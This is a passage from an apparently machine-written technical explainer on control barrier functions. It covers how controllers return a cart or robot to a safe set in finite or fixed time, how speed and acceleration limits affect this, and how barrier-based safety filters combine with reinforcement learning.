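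| Condition | From 1 m | From 100 m | From 10,000 m | Initial speed from 100 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | never | never | never | 100 m/s |
| Linear, aiming 0.1 m inside | 2.4 s | 6.9 s | 11.5 s | 100.1 m/s |
| Finite-time, exponent ½ | 2 s | 20 s | 200 s | 10 m/s |
| Fixed-time | 1.6 s | 2.9 s | 3.1 s | 1,010 m/s |

The margin also helps avoid chattering, which is rapid switching back and forth. A square-root controller that updates at intervals may chatter near the boundary, because a tiny change in h there makes a large difference to the required speed. A controller with a margin passes the boundary smoothly and settles inside. A margin can also compensate for disturbances. In the draught of 0.1 metres per second, the square-root controller comes to rest 1 centimetre outside, while the linear one gets inside if its margin is more than 10 centimetres. *Robust Control Barrier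 and Control Lyapunov Functions with Fixed-Time Convergence Guarantees* (2020) also uses a margin against sensor error, bringing the estimated state far enough inside the target that the true state must also be inside.

### What a limited motor can do

A real cart cannot start at 1,010 metres per second. If its top speed is u and it starts a distance |h₀| from the safe set, it needs at least |h₀|/u seconds to return, and this time grows without limit as the distance increases. So when the control is limited, no single time bound can hold for every starting point, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge.

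They add a slack term δV to the right-hand side of their condition so that the optimisation always has a solution. A larger δ weakens the guarantee. In the example above, δ = 1 raises the time bound from 3.14 to 4.84 seconds, but the bound still holds for every start. With δ = 2.5, the guarantee covers only carts that start less than 0.25 metres outside, and a cart that starts further out may never return.

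A speed limit also changes which condition is quickest. Suppose the cart is 1 metre outside the safe set, can move at 1 metre per second, and each condition's rate is as high as that speed allows at the start. The square-root condition then takes 2 seconds to return the cart and the 0.1-metre margin takes 2.6, whereas driving at full speed would take 1. Both conditions slow the cart as it approaches, although it is allowed to enter at full speed. Aiming for the centre of the safe set, a margin of 2 metres, cuts the time to 1.2 seconds because the cart has hardly begun to slow when it crosses the boundary. All three controllers return the cart in finite time, but later than the speed limit allows.

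Li, Chen and colleagues derive conditions on r and k under which the required control stays within its limits. In their simulation, a robot reached a circle within the required 6 seconds from all ten random starts without touching any of four obstacles. In a separate run with one obstacle, a robot using a controller with exponent ⅓ hit the obstacle after about 5 seconds, while one using their controller avoided it. They explain that the first robot approached the obstacle later and so had less time to react. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot controls its velocity directly and could have avoided the obstacle by standing still. More likely, arriving on time conflicted with avoiding the obstacle, and the program gave up avoiding the obstacle. A designer can prevent this by having the program relax the arrival deadline first. Li, Chen and colleagues also leave resolving such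 conflicts in their own method to future work.

Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, object that finite-time conditions fix the shape of the return and give only an upper bound on how long it takes. They let the designer choose a curve for h that reaches 0 at a set time, and make the system follow it. For a 2-second return from 1 metre, a straight line needs a steady 0.5 metres per second, while the square-root condition needs 1 metre per second at the start. They apply the method to automated cars on a roundabout, which often enter a new segment without a safe gap and have to restore it before the next merging point. The method is for meeting a deadline, since a cart that follows the curve exactly can't arrive early.

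All the numbers so far are for a controller that sets the cart's speed directly. For the cart at the start of this section, the controller sets only the acceleration, so the speed can't jump from 0 to 1 metre per second. The 2026 method of Li, Chen and colleagues doesn't cover such systems yet. Higher-order barrier functions do, by applying one condition to h and a second to the margin by which the first holds. *Higher Order Convergent Control Barrier Functions for Leader-Follower Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) combines them with a convergence time that doesn't depend on the starting state.

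When the cart is 1 metre from its mark and its acceleration never exceeds 1 metre per second squared, two linear conditions with the same rate and a 0.1-metre margin return it in 4.2 seconds. It crosses the mark at 0.08 metres per second. Full acceleration takes 1.41 seconds but overshoots by a metre, and the quickest arrival at rest takes 2 seconds. The barrier controller takes more than twice as long as the quickest arrival at rest, but it uses a rule that it can check at each moment without planning ahead.

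### Joining barrier conditions with learning

Barrier functions can also be used with a learned policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy proposes an action and a filter changes it as little as possible to satisfy the barrier condition. The policy can then be trained on any reward, including one for speed, while the filter handles safety. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes several methods that instead add barrier terms to the policy's loss function. These terms discourage violations but do not rule them out, so one of the methods also verifies the actions formally.

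Recent work of this kind mostly concerns staying inside. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses a version of the linear condition for discrete steps,

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) × h(current state),

and its guarantee assumes a start in the safe set. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns h itself from examples of safe and unsafe states. It bounds the probability that the system leaves the set within a given number of steps, which is a guarantee of durability when outcomes are random. This bound, too, applies only to starts inside the learned set.

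In theory, such a filter seems easy to extend to recovery. Suppose the cart is 6 metres from the centre, so that h = −4, and c = 0.2. If the discrete condition holds with equality at every step, the cart never reaches the safe set, but with a margin of 0.1 metres it does so in 17 steps. The policy could still return the cart faster, and the filter would intervene only when the policy fell behind that schedule.

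Choosing h is difficult. A function trained to be positive on safe examples and negative on unsafe ones can separate the two well without rising steadily as the cart returns to the safe set, and the condition may then push the cart in a useless direction. The score 2 − d has the opposite fault, because a filter based on it prevents the cart from moving away from the safe set, even to get around a shelf.

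For a system without randomness, the negative of the number of steps needed to get home would avoid both faults, because it also rises along the detour. Requiring it to rise by 1 at every step restricts the policy to the shortest paths, while requiring a rise of 1 every two steps lets a cart 10 steps from home take up to 20 and use the extra steps for something else. But a learner that already knew this function would have solved the problem of getting home as soon as possible, and would need the filter only to stay there.
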